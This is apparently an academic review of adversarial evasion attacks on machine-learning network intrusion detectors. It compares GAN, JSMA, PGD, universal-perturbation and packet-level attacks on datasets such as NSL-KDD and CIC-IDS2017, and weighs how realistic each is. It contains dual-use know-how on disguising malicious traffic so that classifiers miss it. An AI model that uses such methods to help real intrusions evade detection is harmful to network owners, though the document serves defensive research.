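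The next table gives detection rates, so lower numbers mean a more successful attack. For the "fewer open" column, the team fixed another 12 features, which left 11 open to change.

| Detection rate (%) | DoS, unaltered | DoS, altered | DoS, fewer open | U2R and R2L, unaltered | U2R and R2L, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 82.4 | 0.04 | 25.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Random forest | 73.3 | 1.3 | 26.0 | 2.4 | 0 |
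| Multilayer perceptron | 82.7 | 1.6 | 48.4 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Logistic regression | 79.9 | 1.2 | 34.0 | 0.6 | 0 |

The detectors caught most of the denial-of-service attacks beforehand and almost none afterwards. Little can be learned from the U2R and R2L results, because none of the seven detectors caught more than 13% of these attacks to begin with. Lin and colleagues attribute these low detection rates to the small number of training examples.

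Their main measure hides this difference. The "evasion increase rate" is one minus the ratio of the detection rate after the records are altered to the rate before. If every record that evaded detection before alteration still does so afterward, the measure equals the success rate on the records that were originally detected, so it does correct for the baseline. But it is 100% whenever detection falls to zero, however low detection was before. It is 100% for logistic regression on U2R and R2L attacks, although the detector caught fewer than one in 150 of these records before they were altered.

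The attack was less effective when it could alter fewer features. The perceptron caught nearly half of the altered floods, up from almost none. K-nearest neighbours caught 71% of them, compared with 77% of the unaltered floods.

*IDSGAN* has no random-noise control. Its generator takes random numbers as input, but the paper does not test random values in the 23 features the generator could change. Those features could take any value within their range, and random changes with that kind of freedom often worked in the experiments by Alhajjar and colleagues. Some of the fall from about 80% to below 2% may therefore have been possible without a GAN.

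Training the generator also requires many labels from the detector. Half of KDDTrain+ contains about 23,000 denial-of-service records, so the detector would have to label about 2.3 million altered records over 100 passes.

### Three attacks on one neural network

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples Against the Deep Learning Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, compared three black-box attacks on a neural network trained on NSL-KDD. The first used the Carlini-Wagner attack on a surrogate trained on the same data, the second used ZOO, and the third a GAN. According to Alatwi and Morisset, the network's F1 score fell by 24% under the surrogate attack, 70% under ZOO and 62% under the GAN.

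ZOO's objective is modelled on Carlini-Wagner's, so the gap between 24% and 70% probably comes mostly from imperfect transfer. The Carlini-Wagner changes are only just large enough to fool the surrogate, so a network with a slightly different boundary may still flag the result. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern with images, where ZOO did about as well as the white-box Carlini-Wagner attack and much better than attacks through a surrogate.

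Alatwi and Morisset criticise Yang and colleagues for placing no constraints on which features could be changed. The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) describes the altered packets as still malicious, but also points out that the attacks produce only feature vectors, not traffic.

Neither review mentions a random-noise control. Such a control matters most for the surrogate attack, because its effect is the smallest. In experiments by Alhajjar and colleagues, random changes raised the evasion rate of a similar network on NSL-KDD by 12 points, although evasion rates and F1 scores are not directly comparable.

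### Noise with the same budget as the attack

A fair control gives the noise the same limit as the attack. For a linear model, the expected difference is easy to work out. An attack with known weights lowers the score by ε · Σ|wᵢ|, but if each feature moves up or down by ε at random, most of the changes cancel out and the score typically shifts by only

ε · √(Σwᵢ²)

In the earlier example with 120 inputs, the attack lowered the score by 3. If all the weights were the same size, random noise would typically move the score by only 0.27 in either direction, and even the best of 250 random attempts would lower it by about 0.8. Noise that works nearly as well as an optimised attack is therefore a sign of a very large perturbation budget, a weak attack or a model that makes errors after almost any change to its inputs.

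Random changes to a few features can sharply lower detection rates if the changes are large enough. Alatwi and Morisset describe an experiment by Apruzzese and colleagues that added random amounts to the duration, bytes and packets of malicious connections in CTU-13, the botnet dataset. The detection rates of a random forest, a perceptron and k-nearest neighbours fell from 93–97% to 31–34%.

Some recent papers test detectors only against random noise. *BERTector* (2025), which builds a detector from a language model, adds four kinds of random noise to the NSL-KDD test set and treats them as adversarial attacks. Under Poisson noise, a random forest scored 80% and logistic regression 82%. Haroon's versions of these models scored about the same on unaltered records, so the noise may not have harmed them. A deep network scored 66%. Without an optimised attack for comparison, these figures measure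 tolerance of noisy data more than resistance to an adversary.

*Boundary-Seeking GAN-Augmented TabTransformer for Adversarially Robust Intrusion Detection* (2026) tests both GAN-generated records and random noise, but on different traffic. The GAN-generated records caused a 100% drop in performance on all three classes tested for every detector that had not trained on such records. The noise test covers only benign traffic, so it measures false alarms, and the random forest raised none. It cannot show whether noise would also have hidden the attacks.

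Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, used both controls on CIC-IDS2017 and N-BaIoT, a dataset of botnet traffic from connected devices. Their targets were XGBoost, a widely used form of gradient boosting, and two pretrained models that classify new records using labelled examples supplied with them. For each target, they trained a surrogate network on the target's output probabilities, attacked the surrogate with a version of PGD, and replayed the altered records against the target. They attacked only records that the target had first classified correctly, and subtracted random noise's success rate at the same ε from the attack's success rate.

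The optimised attack beat the random noise in most settings, but not all. The comparison slightly favours the attack, because PGD tends to push many features close to the limit of ε. The noise is drawn uniformly between −ε and ε, so it moves each feature by only half of ε on average. Moving every feature by exactly ε in a random direction would be a stricter control. Nassiri and colleagues also count any changed prediction as an evasion, so a benign record that starts to trigger an alert would count as a success.

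## Experiments that make altered records obey traffic rules

Many of the attacks described so far change the columns of a flow record independently, as if they were pixels in an image. This can produce records that no traffic could generate, such as a UDP connection with TCP flags. If the rules of network traffic exclude most adversarial examples, detectors may be much safer than image classifiers.

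Sheatsley and colleagues tested this hypothesis in 2020 and rejected it. Later studies, including one led by Sheatsley, found that traffic rules weaken many attacks. The studies disagree partly because they enforce different rules.

### Four kinds of rule

| Kind of rule | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Types and ranges | each value is one that the feature can take | a login indicator is 0 or 1, never 0.4 |
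| Links between features | the values agree with each other | FTP runs over TCP; bytes per second equals total bytes divided by duration |
| Control | the attacker can influence the feature | a sender cannot freely set the round-trip time |
| Preservation of the attack | the altered traffic still does its harm | a flood still overloads its target |

A program can check feature types, ranges and the links between features from the record alone. Checking whether the attacker could make the changes, and whether the attack would still work, also requires knowing the attacker's position and what the attack needs to do.

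McCarthy, Ghadafi and colleagues (2022), in *Functionality-Preserving Adversarial Machine Learning for Robust Classification in Cybersecurity*, reviewed 146 papers and found little research that considered any constraints. They group constraints into limits on values, limits on the number of changed features, and requirements that the attack still work. They also suggest that an attack is more likely to keep working if it changes few features. But changing only the protocol can break a connection.

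### Learning the rules from NSL-KDD

NSL-KDD has no list of rules, so Sheatsley and colleagues extracted them from the training data. They chose the protocol as the "primary feature", meaning one whose value limits the values of others, because the possible services and connection flags depend on it. They then recorded which features occur with each protocol. A single training record containing both was enough to allow a combination. A rule has the form

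x is TCP ⇒ x₁ ∈ Y₁ and x₂ ∈ Y₂ and … and xₙ ∈ Yₙ

where Yᵢ is the set of values that feature i may take in a TCP record.

The rules allow 112 of the encoded features for TCP, 27 for UDP and 29 for ICMP, the protocol that carries pings and error messages. Only TCP records can use the content features, such as failed logins.

These rules are permissive because they compare each feature only with the protocol. Rejected connections and file operations both occur over TCP, so the rules would accept a record of a rejected connection during which somebody edited files.

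The team then adapted JSMA to follow the rules. Plain JSMA either raises or lowers features, depending on a setting. The adaptive version considers both directions at every step and checks each change against the rules. In the paper's example, the attack is about to change the service of a UDP record from TFTP, a simple file-transfer protocol, to FTP. Because FTP runs only over TCP, the algorithm switches the protocol to TCP, sets every feature that TCP does not allow to zero, and considers only TCP features from then on. These repairs count towards the number of changed features.

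The published pseudocode clears old values only when the protocol changes. It has no step that clears the web service value when the attack selects another TCP service, although the actual program may do this elsewhere.

The team also looked for a single change that would work on many records, known as a universal perturbation. An attacker could compute it in advance and apply it immediately. They counted how often the adaptive JSMA had raised or lowered each feature, then applied the *n* most frequent changes to new records. They call this set of changes an adversarial sketch.

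### About four changes per record

The researchers split the NSL-KDD training set into five parts and trained a perceptron on each. They used half of the test set for the adaptive JSMA and the other half for the sketches.

The attack targeted the 3,884 malicious records that one of the five models had detected. It changed an average of 4.18 features, or 3.4% of the encoded inputs, and made 99% or 100% of the records pass as benign in at least three of the four attack families. The paper gives "3.99%" for the remaining family, which is almost certainly a misprint for 99% in class 3, since the figure appears in a list of class numbers and rates.

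Sheatsley and colleagues' attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time on both NSL-KDD and UNSW-NB15, similar to their results on images of handwritten digits and traffic signs. They concluded that the constraints they studied did not make a classifier robust.

On average, 73% of the altered records that fooled one perceptron also fooled perceptrons trained on other parts of the data, and for sketches the average was 97%. On NSL-KDD, sketches with six to nine changes fooled most types of classifier more than 70% of the time. The types tested included logistic regression, a decision tree, a support vector machine and k-nearest neighbours.

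The team suggests that the adaptive JSMA transfers less well because it stops changing a record as soon as the record crosses the decision boundary, while a sketch always makes all its changes. Both transfer rates include any records that the second model would have missed even unaltered.

### Why the attack kept choosing IRC

Nearly all the adversarial examples for NSL-KDD changed the service to IRC, an internet chat protocol, and raised num_access_files, which counts operations on access-control files. The team found that records in the dataset with IRC as the service, or with high values of num_access_files, were overwhelmingly benign.

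The perceptrons had learned to treat IRC as a sign of a safe connection because the simulation behind NSL-KDD contained few attacks that used it. In practice, criminals have long used IRC to control botnets. Sheatsley and colleagues attribute the models' fragility partly to such skewed features and partly to the small number of features. The skew may also explain the high transfer rates, since any classifier trained on these records can learn the same association.

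This makes the result hard to generalise to other detectors. A detector trained on another network's traffic might not treat IRC as a sign of safety, though it could well have learned other shortcuts.

Both changes would also be hard to make in practice. The service column describes the service at the destination. To turn a flood against a web server into IRC traffic, the attacker would have to send it to a chat service, so it would no longer reach the web server. Raising num_access_files requires a session in which someone works with files, but many floods never complete a connection. The learned rules allow both changes because web traffic, IRC and file operations all occur over TCP.

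### Which features can an attacker change?

Alhajjar and colleagues kept the protocol, service and connection flag fixed because they believed changing any of these would make the traffic "non-functional". They cite the 2020 study, without criticising it, as evidence that constrained domains are vulnerable. But their objection applies to its example of switching from UDP to TCP, because an attack on a TFTP server depends on messages that an FTP server does not understand.

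Sheatsley and colleagues agree that an altered flow must keep its attack behaviour, so that a denial-of-service attack still denies service, but they argue that this is hard to verify. Overwhelming a government network takes different traffic from overwhelming a family business, and a fair test of NSL-KDD's attacks would need the hardware and software of the time. It is also difficult to tell whether an attacker learned anything useful from a scan.

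They tested how many features an attacker must control, rather than deciding which features each attack needs. They trained another perceptron on the full training set and selected, as the most typical records of each attack family, the 100 it classified correctly with the most confidence. It classified only 17 R2L records correctly, so the total was 317. They then attacked all 317 records with each of 55,723 random sets of features held fixed, a total of 17.7 million attempts.

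The success rate began to fall noticeably when the attacker controlled only about 12 of the 41 original features, and it was slightly under 50% with five. The skewed columns cannot account for all of these successes. Five features chosen at random from 41 include service or num_access_files only 23% of the time, so at least about half of the successes must have involved neither.

The test shows that an attacker may need only a few features, but a random selection can include features that no attacker controls or that the attack needs to keep unchanged. The experiments by Alhajjar and colleagues test the objection better because they held the disputed columns constant.

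Their published rates imply that, of the NSL-KDD attacks the perceptron originally detected, at least 70% evaded it after the genetic algorithm altered them, at least 81% after the generative network did, and at least 16% after random changes. An attacker therefore does not need to switch the protocol or the service to fool a perceptron on this dataset.

The objection therefore weakens the claim that the records made by Sheatsley and colleagues represent working attacks, but not their broader finding that records can obey such rules and still evade detection. However, Alhajjar and colleagues allowed changes of any size, and neither team generated traffic to test whether the attacks still worked.

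### Stricter rules and the opposite conclusion

Sheatsley, Beugin and colleagues concluded in *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (2021) that constraints do add robustness. They criticised the 2020 method for relying on experts to identify the constraints, and developed a method that learns links among all the features.

Their program starts with a very large set of possible either-or rules and deletes every rule that a real record breaks. One rule might be "the protocol is UDP, or the service is SSH or DNS", which excludes the time protocol NTP over TCP. The program first groups continuous values into ranges. Computing time grows exponentially with the number of features, so the team reduced NSL-KDD from 41 features to 11, which lowered the model's accuracy from 77% to 70%.

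The program learned 5,330 rules from the reduced dataset. One is that a rejected TCP connection carries no bytes, a constraint that the protocol-based rules of 2020 could not express. To give the attacker as much freedom as possible, the team used only the simplest type of rule, which excludes the fewest records.

They then ran PGD on NSL-KDD and on a dataset of phishing websites. After more than ten steps of size 0.01, at least 60% of the altered records broke the rules, and the highest share was 82%. A second program tried to repair these records by changing up to a fifth of their features. It could not repair some of them, and the model classified many of the repaired ones correctly. The largest recovery in accuracy, 34%, was on the phishing data.

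The scoring favours the defender because the study counts every record that still breaks a rule after repair as correctly classified. Some of the rules are also wrong. When the team learned rules from the NSL-KDD training set alone, 1.7% of the genuine test records broke them. A faulty rule can exclude a workable adversarial example and make the detector look safer than it is.

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. PGD changes nearly every feature, so it is likely to break some link between features. The 2021 team also designed an attack that, like JSMA, changes one feature at a time. After ten steps, at most 10% of the records it altered broke the rules, and the program could repair nearly all of those. Constraints therefore hinder attacks designed for images much more than they hinder attacks that change few features.

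The team also tried enforcing the rules at every step of an attack. This sometimes confined the attack to small "archipelagos" of valid records around the original, so they allowed invalid records during the attack and repaired the result at the end.

To preserve the attack's behaviour, Sheatsley and colleagues kept each feature within the range observed for that attack family in the dataset. For example, if every flood in the data has a scaled packet rate of at least 0.75, an altered flood cannot go below that. This rule is easy to check but imprecise. A record can have every value in range and still not describe a working attack, and the rule excludes slower floods that are missing from the dataset but might still overload a small server.

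### Discarding impossible records

Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*, measured how often standard attacks produce valid NSL-KDD records. They altered malicious records with seven attacks on a perceptron, including FGSM, PGD, JSMA, DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner and ZOO. They then kept only the results that had exactly one protocol, a service and flag that matched that protocol, and only zeros and ones in the binary columns.

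Up to 80.3% of the altered records were invalid, depending on the attack. Removing the invalid records reduced the severity of most attacks by 52% to 99.8%. Carlini-Wagner produced the fewest invalid records, but Grini and colleagues consider JSMA the most practical attack, as Wang does.

A filter measures only how often an attack happens to obey the rules. An attacker who builds the rules into the search can do better, as the adaptive JSMA did. Grini and colleagues also write that the 2020 study paid too little attention to numerical links, such as those among duration, packet sizes and byte counts. But their published filter does not check any arithmetic between these features, so some records it accepts may be impossible.

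### Enforcing exact arithmetic

*A Novel and Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, November 2025) enforces such arithmetic on CSE-CIC-IDS2018. The attack can directly change five of the dataset's 76 inputs: the numbers of packets and bytes in each direction, and the duration. Software recalculates another eight from these five, and the remaining 63 stay fixed.

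Suppose a two-second connection sends ten packets with 1,000 bytes in total and receives eight packets with 4,000 bytes. The attacker sends ten more packets with another 1,000 bytes but keeps the duration the same. Five of the eight recalculated features describe the packets sent or the connection as a whole:

| Feature | Formula | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packets sent per second | packets sent ÷ duration | 5 | 10 |
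| Packets per second, both directions | all packets ÷ duration | 9 | 14 |
| Bytes per second | all bytes ÷ duration | 2,500 | 3,000 |
| Average packet size | all bytes ÷ all packets | 278 | 214 |
| Average size of packets sent | bytes sent ÷ packets sent | 100 | 100 |

The other three are the rate and average size of the packets received, and the ratio of packets received to packets sent, rounded down. In this example they stay the same.

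The target was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for correct labels. It classified 99.78% of unaltered test records correctly. The training gave almost no weight to future rewards, so the detector probably behaves much like an ordinary neural classifier.

The rules reduced the effect of BIM, the repeated version of FGSM, by more than half. Most of this reduction probably comes from limiting which features the attack could change. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* found that recalculating eight derived features barely affected detection rates on CIC-IDS2017.

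Zhang and colleagues then built two universal perturbations that followed the same rules. The basic one combines FGSM steps computed for a small sample of training records. The customised one aims to make the network respond to an altered record as it would to the perturbation alone. It does this by maximising the correlation between the network's outputs for the two. These are the approximate evasion rates at the largest budget, an ε of 0.04 on features scaled from 0 to 1:

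| Attack under the rules | Evasion rate |
|---|---|
| FGSM and BIM, computed separately for each record | 40% |
| Basic universal perturbation | 40% |
| Customised universal perturbation | 90% |

An attacker who can tailor the change to each record could also use the universal change, so the best tailored attack must do at least as well as the universal one. The 40% for FGSM and BIM therefore greatly understates how vulnerable the detector is under these rules. These two attacks may do worse because their gradient steps, as the paper describes them, ignore how changing packets or duration affects the eight recalculated features.

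An ε of 0.04 can also be a large change for a small connection, because it is 4% of each feature's whole range.

The rules are incomplete. CICFlowMeter, the program that computed the dataset's features, reports the average gap between packets. This average depends on the duration and the number of packets, but it is not among the eight recalculated features. The rules also let the attack freely change the packets and bytes that the other side sends, which an attacker can usually influence only indirectly.

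*Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Explainability* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same team, keeps the three groups and the recalculation rule. Its attack limits the total distance between the original and altered records instead of the change to each feature, and concentrates the changes on the features that most influence the detector. It outperformed earlier universal perturbations.

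## Tests with real packets and studies of realistic attackers

Even if the features of an evasive record are arithmetically consistent, an attacker still has to find packets that produce that record and do the intended harm.

NSL-KDD is unsuitable for packet-level tests because it contains only finished records, so a researcher cannot alter a packet and recompute its features. Rerunning the dataset's attacks would also require hardware and software from 1998, as Sheatsley and colleagues pointed out. Packet-level research has therefore relied on newer datasets that include recorded packets, such as CIC-IDS2017.

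### Why an attacker cannot simply work backwards from the record

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) describes the difficulty of turning altered features back into real objects, which arises in any field where software computes features from such objects. The paper writes φ(z) = x, where z is the object (here, the traffic), x is the record and φ is the software that computes the features. Usually φ has no inverse, because many different packet sequences can produce the same record and some records match no possible traffic. In most such fields φ has no gradient either, so the attacker can work out which feature to change but not which packet to change.

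One change to the packets also tends to alter several features. In an invented example, a sender spreads 1,000 bytes of content over ten packets in nine seconds, and each packet has 40 bytes of headers. The attacker splits every packet in two to reduce the average content per packet, without changing the total duration.

| Feature of the packets sent | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average content per packet | 100 bytes | 50 bytes |
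| Number of packets | 10 | 20 |
| Average gap between packets | 1 second | 0.47 seconds |
| Total bytes, with headers | 1,400 | 1,800 |

Only the first change was intended. If the detector associates many closely spaced packets with floods, the other three may raise the attack score by more than the first lowers it. Pierazzi and colleagues call these unintended changes side-effect features. If δ is the change the attacker wanted and η the side effects, the detector receives x + δ + η. The side effects are not chosen by following a gradient, so they can help or hurt the attacker.

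Attacks that stop just past the decision boundary, such as DeepFool, are fragile at packet level because a small side effect can push the record back across it. Attacks that go far beyond the boundary can tolerate larger side effects.

Pierazzi and colleagues also prove that a packet-level attack can exist only if a feature-space attack exists under the same limits on the features. The reverse is true only when the attacker can set every feature to any permitted value, as with the pixels of an image. A proof that no feature-space attack exists would therefore rule out packet-level attacks too, as long as its limits on the features were no stricter than those of real traffic. A successful feature-space attack does not show whether a packet-level attack exists, and neither does a failed one, because a better search might have succeeded.

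### Four conditions for a realistic attack

Pierazzi and colleagues list four conditions that any realistic attack must meet. The traffic examples in the table are illustrations.

| Condition | Requirement | Example for network traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Available transformations | the attacker can make every change | a client can delay its own packets but cannot rewrite the server's replies |
| Preserved semantics | the altered object still does what the original did | a port scan still finds the open ports |
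| Plausibility | the result looks genuine to a person who inspects it | an analyst sees an ordinary web session, not hundreds of one-byte packets |
| Robustness to preprocessing | automatic processing before classification does not undo the change | a firewall does not merge the split packets again |

No general method can decide whether two programs behave identically, so Pierazzi and colleagues treat an altered program's semantics as preserved if it passes a set of tests. For a port scan, a researcher could run the original and altered versions against the same machine and compare the open ports they find, but a flow record cannot be tested this way.

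The conditions are hard but possible to meet. Pierazzi and colleagues added working code from harmless apps to Android malware and evaded both a well-known malware classifier and a hardened version of it. Each altered app took a few minutes on average to produce.

Vitorino, Praça and Maia (2023), in *SoK*, a review of 98 publications on intrusion detection, reduce the requirements to two. An altered record must be valid, meaning a network could carry the traffic, and coherent, meaning the traffic still carries out the same kind of attack. Their example is Slowloris, which ties up a web server by keeping many connections open with occasional packets. The original flow leaves 20 to 30 seconds between packets. If an alteration lengthened that gap past 30 seconds, the server would close the connection.

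| Shortest gap | Longest gap | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 22 seconds | 28 seconds | the attack works |
| 18 seconds | 32 seconds | possible but harmless, because the server closes the connection |
| 26 seconds | 24 seconds | impossible |

All three records might fool a classifier. Whether the second is an attack depends on the server's time limit, which is not a feature of the flow, so the same record could describe a working attack on one server and a harmless connection to another.

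Vitorino and colleagues also rate 26 attack methods by whether they could respect the constraints of a network. Only five pass, and two, JSMA and an attack that changes a single feature, would mostly produce harmless or impossible flows. IDSGAN fails, although Lin and colleagues did not change the features they considered essential to each attack. A method called Polymorphic passes because it preserves the features that best separate attacks from benign traffic. But a feature can separate the classes well without being necessary to the attack, as the IRC service does in NSL-KDD.

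The review also warns against adversarial training with unrealistic records, because a model may learn patterns that never occur in traffic and become worse at classifying real traffic.

### Changing recorded packets

In *Towards Evaluation of NIDSs in Adversarial Setting*, Hashemi, Cusack and Keller (2019) attacked three detectors that are trained only on benign traffic and flag anything too different from it. Kitsune scores individual packets, while DAGMM and a third detector, based on a generative network, score whole flows. The attacker is outside the victim's network, has an exact copy of the detector and uses no extra machines. The attack can split packets, change the delays between them and insert decoy packets, but cannot alter the victim's replies.

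An attack counts as a success only if it still does its original harm, follows the network protocols and raises no alert. For the flow detectors, the researchers grouped the features by whether the attacker controls them and whether they depend on other features. For example, the average gap between packets must equal the duration divided by one less than the number of packets.

Hashemi and Keller (2020), in *Enhancing Robustness Against Adversarial Examples in Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, applied the same method to 11 kinds of attack in CIC-IDS2017. They set each detector to a false-positive rate of 10%. Kitsune's average detection rate fell by about 27 points to 17%, not far above the 10% that a detector flagging packets at random would reach. The two flow detectors each averaged about 35% under attack.

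The researchers chose a false-positive rate of 10% because the existing detectors caught too few attacks at 1%. At 1%, the version of Kitsune they attacked detected an average of only 0.44% of unaltered malicious traffic. But a 10% rate would produce an overwhelming number of alerts on a busy network.

Hashemi and Keller also built a detector, RePO+, which hides a random three-quarters of its inputs, tries to reconstruct them, and repeats this with 100 random masks. Under attack, the detection rate of its packet-level version fell by 2.4 points to 62%. Part of the protection comes from chance, because the real detector may apply different masks to a packet that passed the attacker's copy. An attacker who tested each change against many sets of masks might evade it more often.

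The argument that the altered attacks still work is that the victim's machine reassembles split data and that delays leave the content of packets intact. But Hashemi and Keller allowed gaps of up to 15 seconds between packets. Password guessing can still work with such delays, while a flood may become too slow to overwhelm the victim. They also altered recorded traffic, in which the victim's replies are fixed. A live server might respond differently to requests that arrive more slowly or are split differently, which would change the features again.

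*Evaluating and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detectors* (2020), by Han and colleagues, also alters traffic to attack Kitsune, as well as detectors that use other classifiers and flow features. It finds that older methods for evading signature-based detectors have almost no effect on detectors that use machine learning. Disguising a known pattern so that it no longer matches a signature apparently does little to change the sizes and timing that a classifier measures.

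Carrying out the attack against a real target gives better evidence that it still works. For *ASNM Datasets* (2019), researchers exploited vulnerable services while disguising the traffic, and recorded the result. But they checked the disguised attacks against Snort and Suricata, which rely on signatures, so the detection results are weak evidence about trained classifiers.

### Two studies from 2026

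In *NetDiffuser*, Kumar, Tayeen and colleagues (2026) try to make altered records resemble real ones by using a diffusion model, a generative model that learns to remove noise from data step by step. The attack adds noise to a record, then uses the model to remove it, changing selected features slightly at each step to mislead the detector. Kumar and colleagues tested the attack on CIC-IDS2017, UNSW-NB15 and CICDDoS2019, a dataset of distributed denial-of-service attacks, against two multilayer perceptrons and two convolutional networks. The attacker had full access to each detector.

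*NetDiffuser* changes only features that correlate weakly with the others, which gives it 16 to 30 features to change, depending on the dataset. Choosing features this way is a poor substitute for checking which ones an attacker controls. One of the paper's examples of a suitable feature is the size of the smallest packet in the backward direction, which the victim sends. The paper also acknowledges that changing the size of the smallest packet sent can affect the average packet size. *NetDiffuser* edits flow records and produces no packets, so it does not test whether any attack still works after the changes.

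The success rates in *NetDiffuser* also need careful reading, because Kumar and colleagues measure how far accuracy has fallen after a filter called MANDA has tried to remove adversarial records. The table compares the FGSM version of *NetDiffuser* with plain FGSM.

| Detector and dataset | Attack | Accuracy before attack | After attack | After attack and filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer perceptron, UNSW-NB15 | FGSM | 89.1% | 16.4% | 62.2% |
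| | *NetDiffuser* | 89.1% | 65.7% | 46.8% |
| One-layer perceptron, CIC-IDS2017 | FGSM | 95.3% | 5.6% | 71.0% |
| | *NetDiffuser* | 95.3% | 70.1% | 70.3% |
| Five-layer perceptron, CICDDoS2019 | FGSM | 99.8% | 66.0% | 94.3% |
| | *NetDiffuser* | 99.8% | 97.4% | 64.4% |

Without the filter, plain FGSM did far more damage in all three cases. The paper's headline result, a success rate up to 29.93 points higher than that of earlier attacks, comes from the last pair of rows. There the detector without the filter still classified 97.4% of the records correctly after the attack, and accuracy fell to 64.4% only when the filter was added. The results are better evidence of a weakness in MANDA than of a strong attack on the detectors.

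The second study tests PANDA, an attack that Swain and colleagues published in 2024 to get around the missing inverse. PANDA turns each packet into 235 bits that encode its timing, addresses, ports and length, and stacks 235 packets into a square black-and-white image. Each row of the image can be converted back into a packet. The attack applies FGSM only to the timing bits.

*Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Bunzel and Siwakoti, 2026) tested PANDA on port scans, service scans and address spoofing from UQ-IoT, a dataset recorded on real household devices. The target was an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reconstruct benign traffic and flags traffic with a large reconstruction error. The altered images clearly shifted this error. But when the researchers saved the traffic as a packet file and read it back, the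 error returned almost to its value for the original attack.

The paper explains that a packet file stores times in whole microseconds and that timestamps must move forward, which undoes much of the attack's changes to packet timing. The attack's step size probably contributes too, because at the paper's ε of 0.5, a timing bit can end up halfway between 0 and 1, a value that no packet can hold.

Bunzel and Siwakoti conclude that attacks of this type are feasible against realistic traffic. Their own test is evidence against this for PANDA in its present form, though they reasonably expect that later attacks could survive being saved. They assume that changing only the timing preserves the attack and do not run the altered traffic against a device.

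They also built two detectors for the altered traffic. One works on the images before they are saved and caught 99.7% of altered samples with two false alarms in 39,058. The other works on the saved packets and caught 98.6%. Both look specifically at timing because the researchers knew that PANDA changes nothing else. The simulated attacker did not know about either detector.

Feature-space experiments remain common, though some papers now state the limitation. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026), for example, says that its transfer tests analyze feature-level robustness, not attacks that are possible in packets.

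### What an attacker can know and control

An attacker must both find out which changes will work and produce the right packets. Apruzzese and colleagues assess how realistic this is for an attacker who already controls a machine inside the network and wants to remain undetected. They consider five kinds of knowledge or control the attacker might have.

| | Realistic | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | no access | reading it or adding to it |
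| Features | an informed guess at some of them | the complete list |
| Trained model | no access | its structure and weights |
| Feedback from the detector | none, or a few uncertain answers | unlimited queries with clear answers |
| Level of change | the traffic itself | the flow record |

Lack of feedback particularly hinders search methods that need thousands of answers from the detector. A detector sends its alerts to an administrator rather than the attacker, and every query is suspicious traffic that another defence might notice. The attacker could learn something if the network automatically blocks flagged traffic. Otherwise, the attacker would have to reach the detector's logs or buy the same commercial product and experiment on it privately, though the target's copy might have different settings.

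Apruzzese and colleagues apply these criteria to research published up to March 2021. Their table has 34 entries for evasion attacks, a few from the same paper. Half assume full knowledge of both the features and the model, and another seven allow unlimited queries. Only five change traffic instead of flow records, and none of these uses the KDD data. They class the work of Hashemi and colleagues as a feature-space attack, although that work describes changes to packets, so the classification is partly a matter of judgement.

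Apruzzese and colleagues consider an attack by Aiken and Scott-Hayward the most realistic of the network attacks they examine in detail. The attacker knows only some of the features, gets no feedback and alters the traffic itself. On CIC-IDS2017, the attack lowered the detection rate from 99.9% to 70%. Wu and colleagues trained a program by trial and error to add redundant data to botnet traffic. It evaded detection in almost 80% of cases after a few dozen queries, but it needed the detector's answer to each query. The attack with weaker assumptions had the smaller effect, but the experiments used different data and detectors.

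elShehaby and Matrawy (2023), in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, reach a similar conclusion in a paper they revised in March 2026. They argue that an attacker with enough access to query a detector freely would not need gradients, because simple trial and error would do. They see three routes that might be practical:

- making random changes to the traffic without any feedback
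- learning the detector's decisions indirectly, through a side channel
- training a surrogate on up-to-date data that resembles the target's

Random changes require the least knowledge from an attacker, and they did surprisingly well in feature-space experiments by Alhajjar and colleagues. Detectors are therefore not safe just because gradient attacks are impractical.

elShehaby and Matrawy also criticise packet-level research for rarely checking whether the altered traffic is still harmful. In their own experiments, regularly retraining a detector on recent data made gradient attacks less effective, even without adversarial examples in the training data. A surrogate copied from last month's model may no longer match the current one. But retraining carries a risk of its own. Apruzzese and colleagues point out that an attacker inside the network could generate traffic that ends up in the next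 training set, though the attacker could not be sure that it had.

### Evidence from systems in use

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese and other researchers from universities and industry studied how attackers evade machine learning in practice. According to elShehaby and Matrawy, the study could not identify an attacker who had computed gradients to craft a real attack. The study is mainly about other uses of machine learning, but *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites it for the same point about network intrusion. The 2026 paper adds that outsiders can neither see a deployed model's gradients nor easily query it, and that the most practical attacks are simple changes made without feedback.

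This is weak evidence about how often evasion happens. A successful evasion raises no alert, and an investigator who later finds the intrusion may be unable to tell whether the attacker shaped the traffic to fool a classifier or the classifier missed it without being fooled. Companies also do not appear to be trying hard to find out. A survey by Siva Kumar and colleagues (2020), as summarised by Apruzzese and colleagues, found that organisations knew about adversarial attacks but did not treat them as a top priority.

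The clearest tests of deployed systems come from related fields. In 2016, Liang and colleagues attacked the phishing filter built into Google's Chrome browser, as Apruzzese and colleagues describe. They could not read the filter's code, but like anyone with Chrome, they could load as many pages as they wanted and see which ones triggered a warning. This let them work out the type of model and its most important features, then disguise a phishing page so that its score fell from 0.99 to 0.45. An outsider cannot test a network detector on a protected server this way.

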